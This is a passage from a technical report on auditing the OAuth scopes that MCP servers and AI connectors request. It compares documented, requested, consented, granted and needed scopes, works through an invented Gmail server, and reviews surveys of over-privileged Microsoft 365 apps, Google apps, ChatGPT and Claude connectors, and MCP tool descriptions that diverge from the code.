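Two permissions are minimal for an app that has to list and create OAuth permission grants without a signed-in user. Both have level 4, but `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` reaches 11.

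Microsoft may have good reason to rate the narrower permission so high, since creating permission grants is a sensitive power. A list on PowerShell Gallery, a site for sharing scripts, identifies Graph permissions that can lead to full administrator rights. Counting endpoints would miss this danger. But an auditor who looks only at Microsoft's rating would not learn that one permission reaches about thirty times as many endpoints as the other.

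Xu measured how often the two grants in a pair had the same level, giving a grant with several permissions the level of its highest one. In incomparable pairs, the levels matched in 67.4% of cases for work accounts and 74.4% for apps without a signed-in user. When one grant strictly contained the other, they matched in about 61% of cases in both modes. This difference nearly disappeared when Xu counted each distinct pair only once.

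The level is therefore coarse in general, not only for incomparable grants. The 61% matters more for an audit because it concerns requests that are larger than necessary. In those cases the oversized grant and the minimal one had the same level, so an auditor comparing levels would have missed the excess.

Microsoft also flags whether a permission needs an administrator's consent, which adds some information. In 148 incomparable pairs for work accounts, only one of the two grants needed that consent, and in 90 of those pairs the levels were equal.

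Google does not publish privilege levels, so Xu used the verbs and names of Google's methods to reconstruct a five-step scale from FORTIS, a benchmark for over-privileged agents. Three versions of the scale gave the same level to 90.7–98.7% of incomparable Google pairs. The version based only on verbs gave the same level to 92.0% of Google pairs and 89.0–92.0% of Graph pairs, so the high rate comes largely from the scale, and using a different set of scopes would not remove it.

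### What an auditor can conclude

Comparing the footprint of the requested scopes (R) with that of the documented scopes (D) has four possible results.

| Relation between the footprints | Finding |
|---|---|
| A(R) = A(D) | The request matches the documentation, even if the scope names differ |
| A(R) lies strictly inside A(D) | The server asks for less than it documents |
| A(D) lies strictly inside A(R) | The request exceeds the documentation |
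| Neither contains the other | The request is neither larger nor smaller overall, and the finding depends on the risk |

In the first three cases, the auditor doesn't need to judge which operations are dangerous. The fourth case takes more care. For example, a server's documentation may name `bigquery` while the server requests `cloud-platform.read-only`. The request covers services missing from the documentation, but it allows few of the changes to BigQuery data that `bigquery` permits. An auditor who writes only that the request "exceeds" the documentation omits this reduction in write access. A clearer report lists the operations that appear only in A(R) and those that appear only in A(D), then states which risk the verdict concerns, such as data leaks or unwanted changes.

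When comparing a request with the needed scopes (N), the auditor can show that it is larger than necessary by finding one sufficient grant with a strictly smaller footprint. Having several minimal grants matters when the auditor recommends a replacement. It also matters when the request is itself minimal but somebody calls it excessive because a different minimal grant reaches fewer operations, since the disagreement is then about which risks to accept.

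Xu measured the risk of a grant in four ways: the number of operations it allows, the number that change something, the number of services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative functions. At least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders in 43 of 150 incomparable Google pairs (28.7%). The figures for Graph were 23.4% for work accounts and 15.7% for apps without a signed-in user. In the other Google pairs, one grant was less risky on at least one measure and riskier on none, so an auditor has a reasonable basis for preferring it. Still, these measures cannot show how much harm a single operation could do.

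Xu also tested how AI models choose between such grants, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. That would suit systems such as MiniScope, which computes a small set of permissions for an agent and asks the user to approve them.

### What the tables leave out

A footprint built from methods shows what kind of action a scope allows, but usually not which data the action can affect or what limits apply to it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which proposes authorizing agents task by task, gives the example of a scope that allows an agent to make bank transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. Two grants with identical footprints could therefore carry different risks if one applies to a single folder and the other to a whole drive.

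More detail would make grants harder to compare. Information about folders or accounts can reveal new differences between scopes that looked equal or nested, but it can't remove an existing difference, such as a method that one scope allows and another doesn't. Xu therefore treats the measured incomparability among scopes as a lower bound.

The Graph table also doesn't record whether a call needs two permissions together, so Xu treated every listed permission as sufficient on its own. Microsoft notes that some data requires both a Graph permission and a role assigned through a separate system. A grant that looks sufficient in the table may therefore fail, and a token may allow less than its footprint suggests if the user or app lacks the role.

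The smallest scope that covers an app's functions may still allow more than the app needs, and even a perfect table of scopes can't change that. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined how 62 apps use Google data. One example is Slack's Google Drive add-on, which has permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, although its functions require only creating files or changing how they are shared. The study concludes that Google's scopes are too coarse for what many apps do. If that is right, an auditor can find an app over-privileged without being able to name a better scope to request.

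Services could fix part of this by adding scopes. When neither of two minimal grants is smaller than the other, a new scope covering only the operations they share would be smaller than both and still sufficient. Xu found that for 41.3–66.9% of the incomparable pairs, the new scope would fall within an area that the service already covers. The rest would need less common scopes, such as one that cuts across parts of a service that its designers keep separate.

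Any footprint also reflects the permissions table as it stood on a particular date. Microsoft continues to add Graph permissions, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) suggests ways for administrators to spot them, including a script that reads the current list. If a new permission is narrower than the one a server requests, a request that was minimal last month can become oversized even if the server hasn't changed. The table and its date therefore both belong in the audit record.

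Many services don't publish a table that links scopes to operations. Xu tried the same analysis on 1,263 API descriptions from APIs.guru, a public directory, and found no competing minimal grants in 1,500 tasks, because most of the descriptions record only how a program signs in, not what its credential allows. For a service like that, a reviewer has to work out M(s) from the written documentation, the server's code or test calls.

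## Auditing one server: documented, requested, consented, granted and needed scopes

A reviewer audits a server by collecting the five scope lists, turning them into footprints and explaining the differences. Reviewers outside the company that runs the server will rarely see all five lists, so it helps to know which substitutes are acceptable.

### Collecting the lists

For a server with two authorizations, steps 3 to 5 apply to each.

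1. Record the server's version or address, the client's version, the account and the date. Use a test account that has never connected to the server, because an earlier approval can suppress the consent screen.
2. Copy every sentence about access from the README, the directory listing and any scope reference. Next to each, write the operations it implies. This is D.
3. Start the connection, stop at the sign-in page and copy the whole address from the browser. Its `scope` parameter is R.
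4. Save an image of every consent page, including any text behind expandable lines, and note which permissions the user can untick. This is C.
5. Approve the request and read the scopes that the token carries. This is G.
6. Get the list of tools from the running server, find the API methods that each tool's code calls, and look up which scopes those methods accept. A smallest sufficient set is N.

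Documentation may describe access without naming a scope. For example, "Reads and searches your mail" implies `gmail.readonly` for Gmail. The reviewer should record both the sentence and the scope inferred from it, so that someone else can dispute the inference. If no page mentions access, D is empty and the finding is that the server is undocumented. The server's machine-readable scope list can't substitute for documentation, because comparing R with it is often circular.

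In the browser's address bar, R appears as one string with `%20` or `+` between the scopes. The upstream request may come several redirects later and pass too quickly to copy, but the browser's developer tools log the addresses. Some clients send the request to the authorization server in advance and put only a reference in the address. The reviewer then needs the authorization server's logs or has to use the consent screen as a rough guide to R.

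A client's settings file is a weaker substitute. In a tutorial for Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, Google puts `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` in the settings for its Gmail server. But settings show what somebody configured, and the client may send something else, as OpenAI's conflicting accounts of Codex suggest.

For C, the reviewer needs the wording on the consent screen as well as the scope names. Google's machine-readable table for the Gmail API describes `gmail.modify` as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account", which omits that the scope also lets its holder move mail to the trash and change labels. A reviewer who reconstructed C from the scope name would assume the user knew about both. If the screen doesn't appear, removing the app from the account's list of connected apps usually brings it back. In a company, an administrator may have approved the app for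 everyone, in which case C is what the administrator saw.

The granted scopes, G, are easiest to read in the authorization server's reply when it issues the token. Some tokens can also be decoded to show their scopes, and Google runs a service that returns the scopes of a token sent to it. A token works like a password, so it is unsafe to paste a live one into an unknown decoding website.

A remote MCP server does not expose its upstream token, so the reviewer has only indirect evidence of the granted scopes (G). The user's account page may list what the app can do, and Google directs administrators to the OAuth events in their security logs. If neither is available, the reviewer can use the requested scopes (R) in place of G and mark the result as an estimate.

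### Why a tool description can't replace the code

Deriving N from the server's own list of tools is safer than relying on the list in the documentation. Google's *MCP Reference* documents a request, `tools/list`, that returns every tool a server currently offers, and the example doesn't include an access token. The result can differ from the setup guide. According to the labeling tool's description in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the model should use another tool, `apply_sensitive_message_label`, to mark mail as trash or spam. The nine-tool version of Google's setup guide omits that tool, so a reviewer who mapped only those nine would have missed it.

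A complete list of a server's tools doesn't show which API methods they call. Developers write tool descriptions to help a model choose a tool, and MCP has no step that checks the descriptions against the code. Researchers have studied how far descriptions diverge from code, but even an accurate description can leave out the details that determine which scopes a tool needs.

A tool described as "search mail" may need more than Gmail's search method, which, according to Google Cloud, returns only message and thread identifiers. To show subject lines, the tool must call a second method to fetch each message. Instead of using the Gmail API, it could connect through IMAP, an older protocol that mail programs use to read a mailbox. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts all use of IMAP, and of the related protocols SMTP and POP3, under `https://mail.google.com/`, the broadest mail scope. The same description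 could therefore fit a tool that works with `gmail.readonly` or one that needs a scope allowing permanent deletion of mail.

If the code is closed, the reviewer can ask the developer which methods each tool calls, or connect with a narrower token and run every tool. If every tool works, the narrower grant is enough for the calls made in the test, but the code may make other calls in cases the test didn't cover, such as when a search finds no results or a message has an attachment.

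### Four kinds of mismatch

With the lists in hand, the reviewer compares their footprints.

| Mismatch | Test | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested but undocumented (R beyond D) | R allows operations that D doesn't | Old documentation, a scope copied from sample code, a client that requests every published scope, concealment | Narrow the request, or document it and explain why |
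| Granted beyond what was shown (G beyond C) | G allows operations that the consent screen didn't describe | Vague wording, scopes left from an earlier approval, a broad default | Revoke the token, correct the screen, reconnect |
| Documented but unneeded (D beyond N) | D allows operations that the tools don't need | Retired features, one scope list for all users, no narrower scope on offer | Drop the scope, or offer a smaller set of tools |
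| Too little to work (N beyond G) | A tool needs an operation that G doesn't allow | A scope the user declined, a new tool, an error in the mapping | Request the scope when the tool needs it, or remove the tool |

An undocumented request can have an innocent cause. On Google's community forum, a developer called Tsutsumi reported that they could receive mail with the `https://mail.google.com/` scope but could not connect with any other. Connecting through IMAP would produce this pattern, though other faults in the code could too. Developers in that position may well release their software with the scope that works.

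Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to replace the full Drive scope with narrower ones, and asks anyone who wants an exception for evidence that the app loses functionality. Auditors can apply the same test to an MCP server by asking its developer which tool fails under the narrower scope. If the developer can name the tool, the auditor can check the claim.

The granted scopes can exceed those on the consent screen when the authorization server adds scopes from earlier approvals. With Google's `include_granted_scopes` option, the token issued after a user approves one new permission can also carry older ones. The user approved all of them, but at different times and perhaps for different features.

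A server that does not limit scopes can grant a broad request in full. In an issue report about the MCP module for Drupal, a widely used website system, a user reported that sign-in succeeded with every scope the client requested (Drupal, 2026). A contributor proposed a setting that would let administrators choose which scopes the module allows, but the change was still awaiting review as of 27 January 2026. The setting would protect the site even when reviewers cannot change the client.

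A single default list can include scopes that are documented but unneeded. Workato, which sells automation software, publishes the scopes that its Gmail connection requests by default. They cover reading and sending mail, editing labels and seeing the user's email address. A user who doesn't want the agent to send mail can select other scopes when setting up the connection.

The last mismatch, too few scopes for a tool to work, can come from the audit itself. Four of the nine tools in the earlier Google guide add or remove labels. According to the Gmail API table, changing labels on a message or thread requires either `gmail.modify` or `https://mail.google.com/`, and the guide listed neither. If the documentation was right, those four tools could not have worked. Either Google's MCP server applied different rules from the API, or the guide left out a scope. Calling a labeling tool with a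 token carrying the two documented scopes would have shown which. A reviewer should make such a call before reporting a tool as broken.

### An invented mail server

Example Mail is an invented server. Google's scopes and method tables in this example are real.

Example Mail is a remote MCP server for Gmail with two tools, `search_mail` and `read_message`. The only sentence on access in its README states that the server reads and searches the user's mail. The reviewer connects a test account and fills in both sets of lists.

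| List | AI application to Example Mail | Example Mail to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Documented (D) | Reading and searching mail | Reading and searching mail, which implies `gmail.readonly` |
| Requested (R) | `mail:read`, `offline_access` | `https://mail.google.com/`, `contacts` |
| Consented (C) | "Read your mail" | "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail"; "See, edit, download, and permanently delete your contacts" |
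| Granted (G) | Same as R | Same as R, according to the account's list of connected apps |
| Needed (N) | `mail:read` | `gmail.readonly`, `contacts.readonly` |

Apart from `offline_access`, the first authorization matches the documentation, so the audit turns on the second.

The reviewer reads the code to find N for the second authorization. `search_mail` sends the user's search text to `users.messages.list`, then calls `users.messages.get` for each result. `read_message` calls `users.messages.get` and returns the full text. The README doesn't mention that when the user types a name instead of an email address, `search_mail` looks up the address with a contacts method, `people.searchContacts`.

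For the two mail methods, the choice is between four scopes. The counts come from Google's Gmail table of 13 April 2026, which lists 79 methods.

| Scope | Methods allowed | Search by text | Read message text | Delete mail permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://mail.google.com/` | 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `gmail.modify` | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | 32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| `gmail.metadata` | 10 | No | No | No |

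All four scopes appear in the table's entries for both methods, and each footprint lies inside the one above it. A calculation based only on method names would therefore choose `gmail.metadata`. But that scope doesn't allow search text or give access to message bodies, so both tools would fail. The smallest scope that works is `gmail.readonly`. A script that reads only the scope lists would miss the restrictions on `gmail.metadata`, which are in the descriptions of the methods' parameters.

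The requested scope, `https://mail.google.com/`, allows 21 methods that `gmail.readonly` does not. Nine act on messages, four on threads, four on drafts and four on labels. Two of the 21 send mail, and three permanently delete messages or threads. No other scope allows those three deletions; Google Cloud confirms this for single messages. Google's guide tells developers to request the broad scope only if their application has to delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash. Example Mail has no tool that deletes anything.

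Method counts can understate or overstate what `https://mail.google.com/` allows. A holder of this scope can read a mailbox through IMAP and send through SMTP, neither of which is among the 53 methods. But the scope doesn't allow any of the methods that change mail settings, such as creating a filter or a forwarding address, so it would be wrong to write that Example Mail could "do anything in Gmail".

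Google's sensitivity classes wouldn't have exposed the excess either. `https://mail.google.com/` and `gmail.readonly` are both in the top class, "restricted", and require the same kind of verification. Switching to the narrower scope may therefore not reduce Google's review, which weakens one incentive for developers to switch.

The code does need some access to contacts, but the server requests `contacts` even though `people.searchContacts` also accepts the narrower `contacts.readonly`. In Google's *People API* table, at least 11 methods accept `contacts` but not `contacts.readonly`, including one that deletes contacts in batches. Google's setup guide for its Google Workspace MCP servers lists `contacts.readonly`.

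The reviewer can now write the findings.

- Mail access is requested but undocumented beyond reading. The developer should replace `https://mail.google.com/` with `gmail.readonly`.
- Contacts access is also requested but undocumented, and the code needs only part of it. The developer should request `contacts.readonly` and add the lookup to the README, or remove the lookup and ask users to type addresses.
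- The grant doesn't exceed what the consent screen showed. Google's wording covered permanent deletion of both mail and contacts, so anyone who read it knew more about the server's access than the README told them.

After these changes, the token would still allow 32 Gmail methods, although the tools call only two. Nineteen of the 32 read settings such as filters and forwarding addresses. Google offers no narrower scope that can search by text and return messages, so the report should describe the excess access as a limit of the service, not a fault of the developer.

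The verdict would change if `search_mail` used IMAP, because the tool would then need the `https://mail.google.com/` scope and would break with a narrower one. The mismatch with the README would remain, and the useful recommendation would be to rewrite the tool for the Gmail API.

Correcting the request doesn't narrow the scopes of tokens that Example Mail already holds. The developer has to revoke them, or users have to disconnect and approve the smaller request. The reviewer should then repeat steps 3 to 5 and run both tools, including a search by name, to confirm that the narrower scopes are enough.

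### Two real scope lists

Example Mail's documentation was one sentence long. Ping Identity publishes far more for the MCP server of its identity cloud, which stores companies' user accounts and login rules. Ping Identity's *Scopes*, dated August 2026, lists 18 scopes with a purpose for each. One of them, `aic:mcp:access`, is required for every request. The others mostly come in pairs for reading and writing, so an agent that only searches logs should need only `aic:mcp:access` and `aic:mcp:logs.read`.

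A user who copies Ping Identity's ready-made list for sandbox and development environments gets all 18 scopes, including those for deleting user records and for restarting the service to apply changed variables. The list for test, staging and production environments has ten scopes, of which only `aic:mcp:reports.write` permits writing. Eight scopes work only in sandbox and development environments, so what a token permits depends on where it is used, and an audit record should name the environment. As of the page's date, the server was available only in sandboxes, so the production list describes a planned service.

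Ping Identity also warns that some clients discover the scopes automatically and request all of them. It names Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code with GitHub Copilot and Codex CLI as clients that discover scopes, but doesn't say which clients request them all, so a reviewer has to capture R for each client.

The table is more useful for identifying documented scopes (D) than needed scopes (N). Several scopes bundle operations, so a person who needs `aic:mcp:identities.write` to correct a user's record also gets the power to delete records. `aic:mcp:esv.read` covers reading "environment secrets and variables", but the description doesn't make clear whether this includes the secrets' values. That matters more to a security team than most of the write scopes on the list. A separate page lists the tools that each scope unlocks, and checking that the server enforces this mapping would require test calls.

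Auth0, another sign-in company, keeps scope information in the code of its MCP server. The file *scopes.ts*, copied in Glama's directory of MCP servers, sets an empty default scope list, with the comment "security by default". It also contains a function that collects the scopes each of the server's tools declares as required and removes duplicates. If one tool declared `read:logs` and two others declared `read:clients`, the function would return those two scopes.

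This arrangement is easier to keep current than a README, because declaring a new tool's scopes also updates the combined list. The list is a good starting point for N, but the function doesn't check the developer's declarations against the API calls that the tools make. It treats a tool that declares nothing as needing no scopes, even if the developer forgot the declaration. It also combines scope names without comparing what they allow, so it would keep a narrow scope next to a broad one that already includes it.

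The file doesn't show which scopes the server requests when a user signs in. The empty default suggests that it requests few, but the function could supply all of them at once. The authorization URL would show which happens.

### Differences that look worse than they are

Some differences between the lists don't deserve a finding, or deserve a milder one.

The scope `offline_access` belongs on a separate line of the audit, for how long access lasts. Google uses the parameter `access_type=offline` in its authorization address instead of this scope, so a reviewer who searches only the scope list would miss it. A reviewer can still fairly object to lasting access when the user wanted only a single job done.

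Identity scopes let a service find out who has signed in. Common ones are `openid`, `email` and `profile`, and Google has longer names for the last two. Workato needs the email address scope to establish any Gmail connection, so requesting it is no sign that the server does something undocumented. A strict footprint comparison will still flag the scope, because two methods in Google's table that look up people accept it. The reviewer can note its purpose without investigating further, unless the server also requests the separate scopes for details such as a birthday or street address.

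A list of scopes can overstate the access it gives when one scope includes others. Workato's default Gmail list has one scope each for editing labels, sending and reading mail, plus the broader `gmail.modify`. In Google's table, `gmail.modify` alone allows the same 50 methods as all four scopes combined. Removing the other three would therefore not reduce access, but removing `gmail.modify` would take away the ability to trash mail.

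A reassuring name can cause the opposite error. The scope `contacts.other.readonly` covers contacts that Google saved automatically, and its description mentions only seeing and downloading them. But according to Google's table, a server with this scope can also make a small change by copying one of those contacts into the user's main contact list.

### Repeating the audit

An audit describes one server on one day, so the reviewer should save a baseline for later comparison. It should include the documentation, both authorization addresses, screenshots of the consent screens, the granted scopes, the output of `tools/list`, the code version, and the revision date of the upstream service's method table. The authorization addresses can contain session identifiers, so the reviewer should keep only their scope parameters. The baseline should not include tokens.

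OWASP recommends reviewing permissions at regular intervals and whenever they change. It also recommends an alert for every increase, with a written justification and an approval. A script can automate much of this by fetching the tool list, the published scopes and the README each night and comparing them with the saved copies. When something differs, only part of the audit needs repeating.

| Change | What to collect or check again |
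|---|---|
| A tool appears, or its code changes | N, then compare it with D and G |
| The server publishes different scopes | R, C and G |
| The README or scope reference changes | D |
| The client gets a new version | R, C and G |
| The upstream service revises its method table | The footprints of all five lists |

Regular reviews catch changes that scripts don't detect, such as a feature that people have stopped using. They also give the reviewer a chance to shrink grants, which the protocol doesn't do on its own because clients add new scopes to the ones they already requested.

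Checking a new tool is most urgent because the tool may work under an old approval. If Example Mail's developer ignored the audit and later added a tool called `delete_message`, that tool could permanently delete the mail of everyone who had approved the original request.

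## Surveys of apps, connectors and MCP servers

Surveys are needed to show how often servers request excessive permissions, since an audit of one server can't. The most relevant surveys cover ordinary office apps rather than MCP servers. They also define excess differently, comparing an app's permissions with those of similar apps, with the functions in its description, or with the minimum its tools need to run. These definitions affect the results so much that one survey's figure of 13% and another's of 81% could describe much the same kind of app.

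### Microsoft 365 apps compared with similar apps

*Lost in Permissions* is the largest of these surveys. Longo and colleagues started from the 8,232 apps listed in Microsoft's marketplace in September 2025. The marketplace published descriptions, but full permission lists appeared only after installation, so the researchers wrote a program that tried to install the apps in a test tenant, an organization's separate space within Microsoft 365. The program signed in as an administrator, accepted the consent prompts and copied each app's permissions from the administrator's portal. Of the five lists, the survey collected the documented and granted scopes, but not the requests or the text of the consent screens.

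The program worked for 432 apps. Many installations failed at the consent step, and other apps requested no permissions or required the user to register elsewhere first. The researchers added apps from the Teams and SharePoint catalogs and 285 apps from their own university's tenant. After they removed duplicates, doubtful matches and unusable descriptions, 1,069 apps remained.

They read the small number as a sign that the ecosystem is opaque. This has some support, since of three Microsoft pages offering the same Wikipedia app, only the one in Teams told the user anything about permissions. But a failed installation doesn't show that a developer hid anything, and an app that requests no permissions has none to disclose. Leaving out those apps also biases the sample toward apps that request permissions, so the survey can't show what share of all Microsoft 365 apps request too much.

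Longo and colleagues couldn't see the apps' code, so they used the permissions of similar apps as a substitute for the needed scopes (N). Software grouped the apps by description into 24 topics, ranging in size from legal assistants (12 apps) to file managers (122). Three anomaly-detection algorithms, which look for unusual cases without labeled examples, then compared each app's permissions with those of the others in its topic. The researchers counted an app as anomalous only if all three algorithms flagged it, as they did for 139 apps (13%).

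They also scored individual permissions. Suppose a topic has n apps, and a share p of them request a certain permission. For an app that requests it, the permission's surprise score is

S = −log p / log n

For an app that doesn't request the permission, 1 − p replaces p. In a hypothetical topic of 60 apps, a permission scores 1 if only one app requests it. If six apps request it, it scores 0.56 for each of them, and if half do, it scores 0.17.

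The score measures rarity, not danger. Vacation Tracker, an app for managing paid leave, has a permission to change mailbox settings that scored 1.00, the maximum. Its permission to change the calendar events of everyone in the organization scored only 0.30.

Comparing apps with their peers also flags some cautious apps and misses some that ask for too much. The algorithms flagged TeamOrgChart, which draws organization charts, because it asked for only five basic permissions. They flagged Brochesia, which helps field workers solve technical problems, because all its permissions applied to a single team, a cautious choice that few developers in the sample made. They did not flag HubSpot and Applauz, whose descriptions are about notifications but which asked to read Teams conversations, because many other notification apps asked for the same thing. The true rate of over-privilege could therefore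 be higher or lower than 13%.

### Checking the unusual apps

To test whether unusual apps were riskier, the researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 the descriptions and permissions of the 65 most unusual and 65 least unusual apps in each ranking. The model labeled most of the least unusual apps coherent and safe, and most of the unusual ones coherent but risky, typically because a permission fit the app's purpose but was much too broad. For instance, the mind-mapping app Mindomo needs to save files, but it held `Files.ReadWrite.All`, which covers files across the organization. The model labeled 13 to 15 of the most unusual apps in each ranking coherent and safe, mostly because, like Brochesia, they used narrow permissions that few other apps use.

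Longo and colleagues also inspected eight flagged apps by hand. They report that six had permissions that looked excessive, but their notes on the individual apps support this for only four, which are the clearest cases of over-broad access in the survey. Of the other four, they describe TeamOrgChart as having too few permissions, and they found suitable permissions in Brochesia and in Vizerto, an AI assistant for business questions. They accept that Podio's broad permissions fit its purpose of automating workflows.

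| App and purpose | Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation Tracker, for paid leave | `Calendars.ReadWrite`, held by the app itself | Changing calendar events for every user |
| | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | Changing users' mail settings |
| Seismic for Outlook, for sharing sales material | `Directory.Read.All` | Reading the organization's whole directory |
| monday.com, for managing projects | `UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All` | Reading and changing every user's sign-in methods, such as phone numbers |
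| Officely, for booking desks | `ChatMember.ReadWrite.All` and `Chat.ManageDeletion.All` | Adding or removing members in any chat, and deleting any message |

The researchers didn't observe what the apps did with these permissions. Features missing from the descriptions could explain some of them, though it is hard to think of one that would require a desk-booking app to delete any colleague's messages. The team chose the eight apps to illustrate the method, so the result of four out of eight can't be used as an error rate for the other 131.

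Earlier research on phones used a similar approach. In 2014 Gorla and colleagues built CHABADA, which grouped Android apps by their descriptions and looked for behavior that didn't fit, and Longo and colleagues built on that work. Other researchers compared the permissions that Android apps requested with the functions their code called. An early study cited in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) found that a third of the apps requested more permissions than they needed. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) examined 100 of the roughly 420 Chrome Web Store apps that worked with Google Drive, checking by hand for extra permissions. Researchers can take apart an Android app's code because it is on the phone, but much of an OAuth app's code runs on its developer's servers, so surveys of OAuth apps rely heavily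 on descriptions.

### Google apps compared with their functions

*OAuthHub* reports a much higher figure for a different question, finding that 50 of 62 Google apps (81%) requested more data than they needed. The researchers installed apps from Google Workspace Marketplace until the last ten had added no new type of data request. Two of them independently judged from each app's description what data it needed, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

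Much of the gap between 81% and 13% comes from how these researchers defined need. They based it on the data a function uses, which can be narrower than any scope. TripIt organizes travel plans, so it needs emails about transport and lodging, while Wellybox needs receipts. Gmail has no scope limited to either kind of email, so an app can count among the 50 even if its developer chose the narrowest scope available. The 81% shows how often Google's scopes don't match apps' needs, and only part of it reflects careless requests.

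Inferring an app's needs from its description can also overstate the excess, because the description may omit a feature that uses the data. As a check, the researchers observed 11 of the apps with browser tools and instrumentation.

The same apps also had excess access that scope lists don't show. Seven needed data only once, when the user set them up, and 36 needed it only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram. Only 19 had to fetch data on a schedule. More than two-thirds of the apps therefore had no use for a token that kept working while the user was away, however narrow its scopes.

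### Connectors in ChatGPT and Claude

A connector is a ready-made link between an AI assistant and a service such as Gmail. The user approves a fixed set of permissions when connecting, and later calls go ahead without further approval. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) audited nine connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. They recorded the permissions each connector requested at sign-in and the actions it offered. They calculated the smallest set of permissions that would support those actions, then compared how many API methods the two sets allowed. Six of the nine connectors requested broader permissions than they needed.

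| Connector | Methods allowed by the request | Methods allowed by the calculated minimum | Surplus access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | Changing and deleting mail |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | Changing and deleting events |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Sharing details and information about collaborators |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 methods, not itemized |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 | Changing and deleting files |
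| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | Three methods, not itemized |

This is the most direct evidence about AI tools, because it compares requested scopes (R) with an estimate of needed scopes (N). ChatGPT's interface described the Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, and its Dropbox connector offered only reading, so the connectors requested more access than the product disclosed to users. The surplus for Claude's Drive connector came from an optional scope, which a user could have left out. Zhu and colleagues label this connector "Google Storage" in their results, but their discussion makes clear that they mean Drive.

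They give method counts and describe the surplus without naming scopes. The Gmail counts, 50 and 32, match those for `gmail.modify` and `gmail.readonly` in the Example Mail audit, so these are probably the scopes. If ChatGPT's connector requested `gmail.modify`, the surplus is 18 methods, and "deleting" mail means moving it to the trash. The match isn't proof, because Workato's four default scopes also add up to 50 methods, and Google's table may have changed between the two dates. For the other five connectors, the counts are not enough to identify the scopes.

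Claude's Gmail connector had the same calculated minimum of 32 methods and requested no more than that, so OpenAI could apparently have made the same narrower request. Its developers may have had a reason for requesting more, such as a planned feature for editing mail or one app registration shared among several products. To justify the extra access under the audit's test, they would have to name a tool that fails without it.

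Zhu and colleagues based their minimum on the actions each connector advertised, so it would be too small if a connector made hidden calls to other methods. A grant that allows fewer methods may also include some that the larger grant doesn't. The nine audited connectors link to famous services and are weak evidence about the rest. Five of them were ChatGPT connectors, while *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) lists 856 third-party MCP connectors in ChatGPT's catalog, along with 32 of OpenAI's own, 29 of which require OAuth. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed the audited connectors since December 2025.

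Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, report that the remote MCP servers they assessed for Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, gave agents the same access as the person who authorized them. One example was the official server of Atlassian, which makes the wiki Confluence and the ticket system Jira. A company's administrator couldn't let agents edit wiki pages while barring them from changing tickets, or keep them out of particular projects. Okta has a stake in this finding because current and former Okta architects wrote a proposed standard that would give administrators such control. The finding also dates from June 2025, when MCP had no rule for choosing scopes. But where a grant copies the user's own access, nobody can request less, and a survey of scope names would not detect the excess access.

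### Tool descriptions compared with code

The largest relevant survey of MCP servers looks at descriptions and code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and ran a four-step detector on each tool.

1. It took the tool's name, input specification and description.
2. It collected the tool's code, the project's own functions that this code calls, up to three levels deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests.
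3. It asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description matched the code, and in a separate prompt whether the two conflicted.
4. If the answers differed, a further prompt weighed the two explanations and chose a verdict.

The detector found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a usable description. These tools came from 775 servers (35% of the total). Another 2,170 tools had no description, perhaps because their developers didn't realize that a common MCP toolkit builds descriptions from code comments.

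People checked 400 of the detector's verdicts and found that eight of the 200 tools it had marked inconsistent were fine, while five of the 200 it had passed were inconsistent. Shi and colleagues report that the detector caught 97% of the inconsistencies in this sample, but half the sample consisted of tools it had flagged, which are much rarer among servers in general. If it wrongly passes 2.5% of tools, it missed about 380 of the 15,123 it passed, and the true rate of inconsistency among tools with descriptions is closer to 13%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the published rate is, if anything, low.

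The results depended heavily on the prompt. The model caught 47% of the real inconsistencies in the checked sample when asked only whether the description and code matched, and all of them when asked only whether the two conflicted, though about a fifth of its alarms were then false. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5.2's labels in the Microsoft survey, where the model chose among four verdicts in one prompt and a different wording might have moved many apps from one label to another.

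A tool can be inconsistent with its description without having too much access. The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that promised more than the code could do. A reviewer who worked out N from such a description would include too many scopes, and a developer who did the same would request them. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% and can cause the opposite error. For example, one tool is described as running database queries "safely" but accepts any command and saves the changes, so anyone who thought it was read-only would underestimate what it can do to the data.

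Other side effects have no connection with scopes. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service, and another repeats a message back with a secret key attached. The OAuth grant would look the same with or without these behaviors, so the 9.93% doesn't measure the rate of scope mismatch. It does show how often a reviewer who trusted the descriptions would be wrong.

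Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the sample but accounted for 60.3% of the cases, and tools on the same server tended to share the same type of fault. A reviewer who finds one bad description should therefore read the code of every other tool on that server. The survey covers only Python code that the researchers could obtain, so it leaves out servers in other languages and closed-source hosted servers such as Google's.

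### Why the share of servers using OAuth varies

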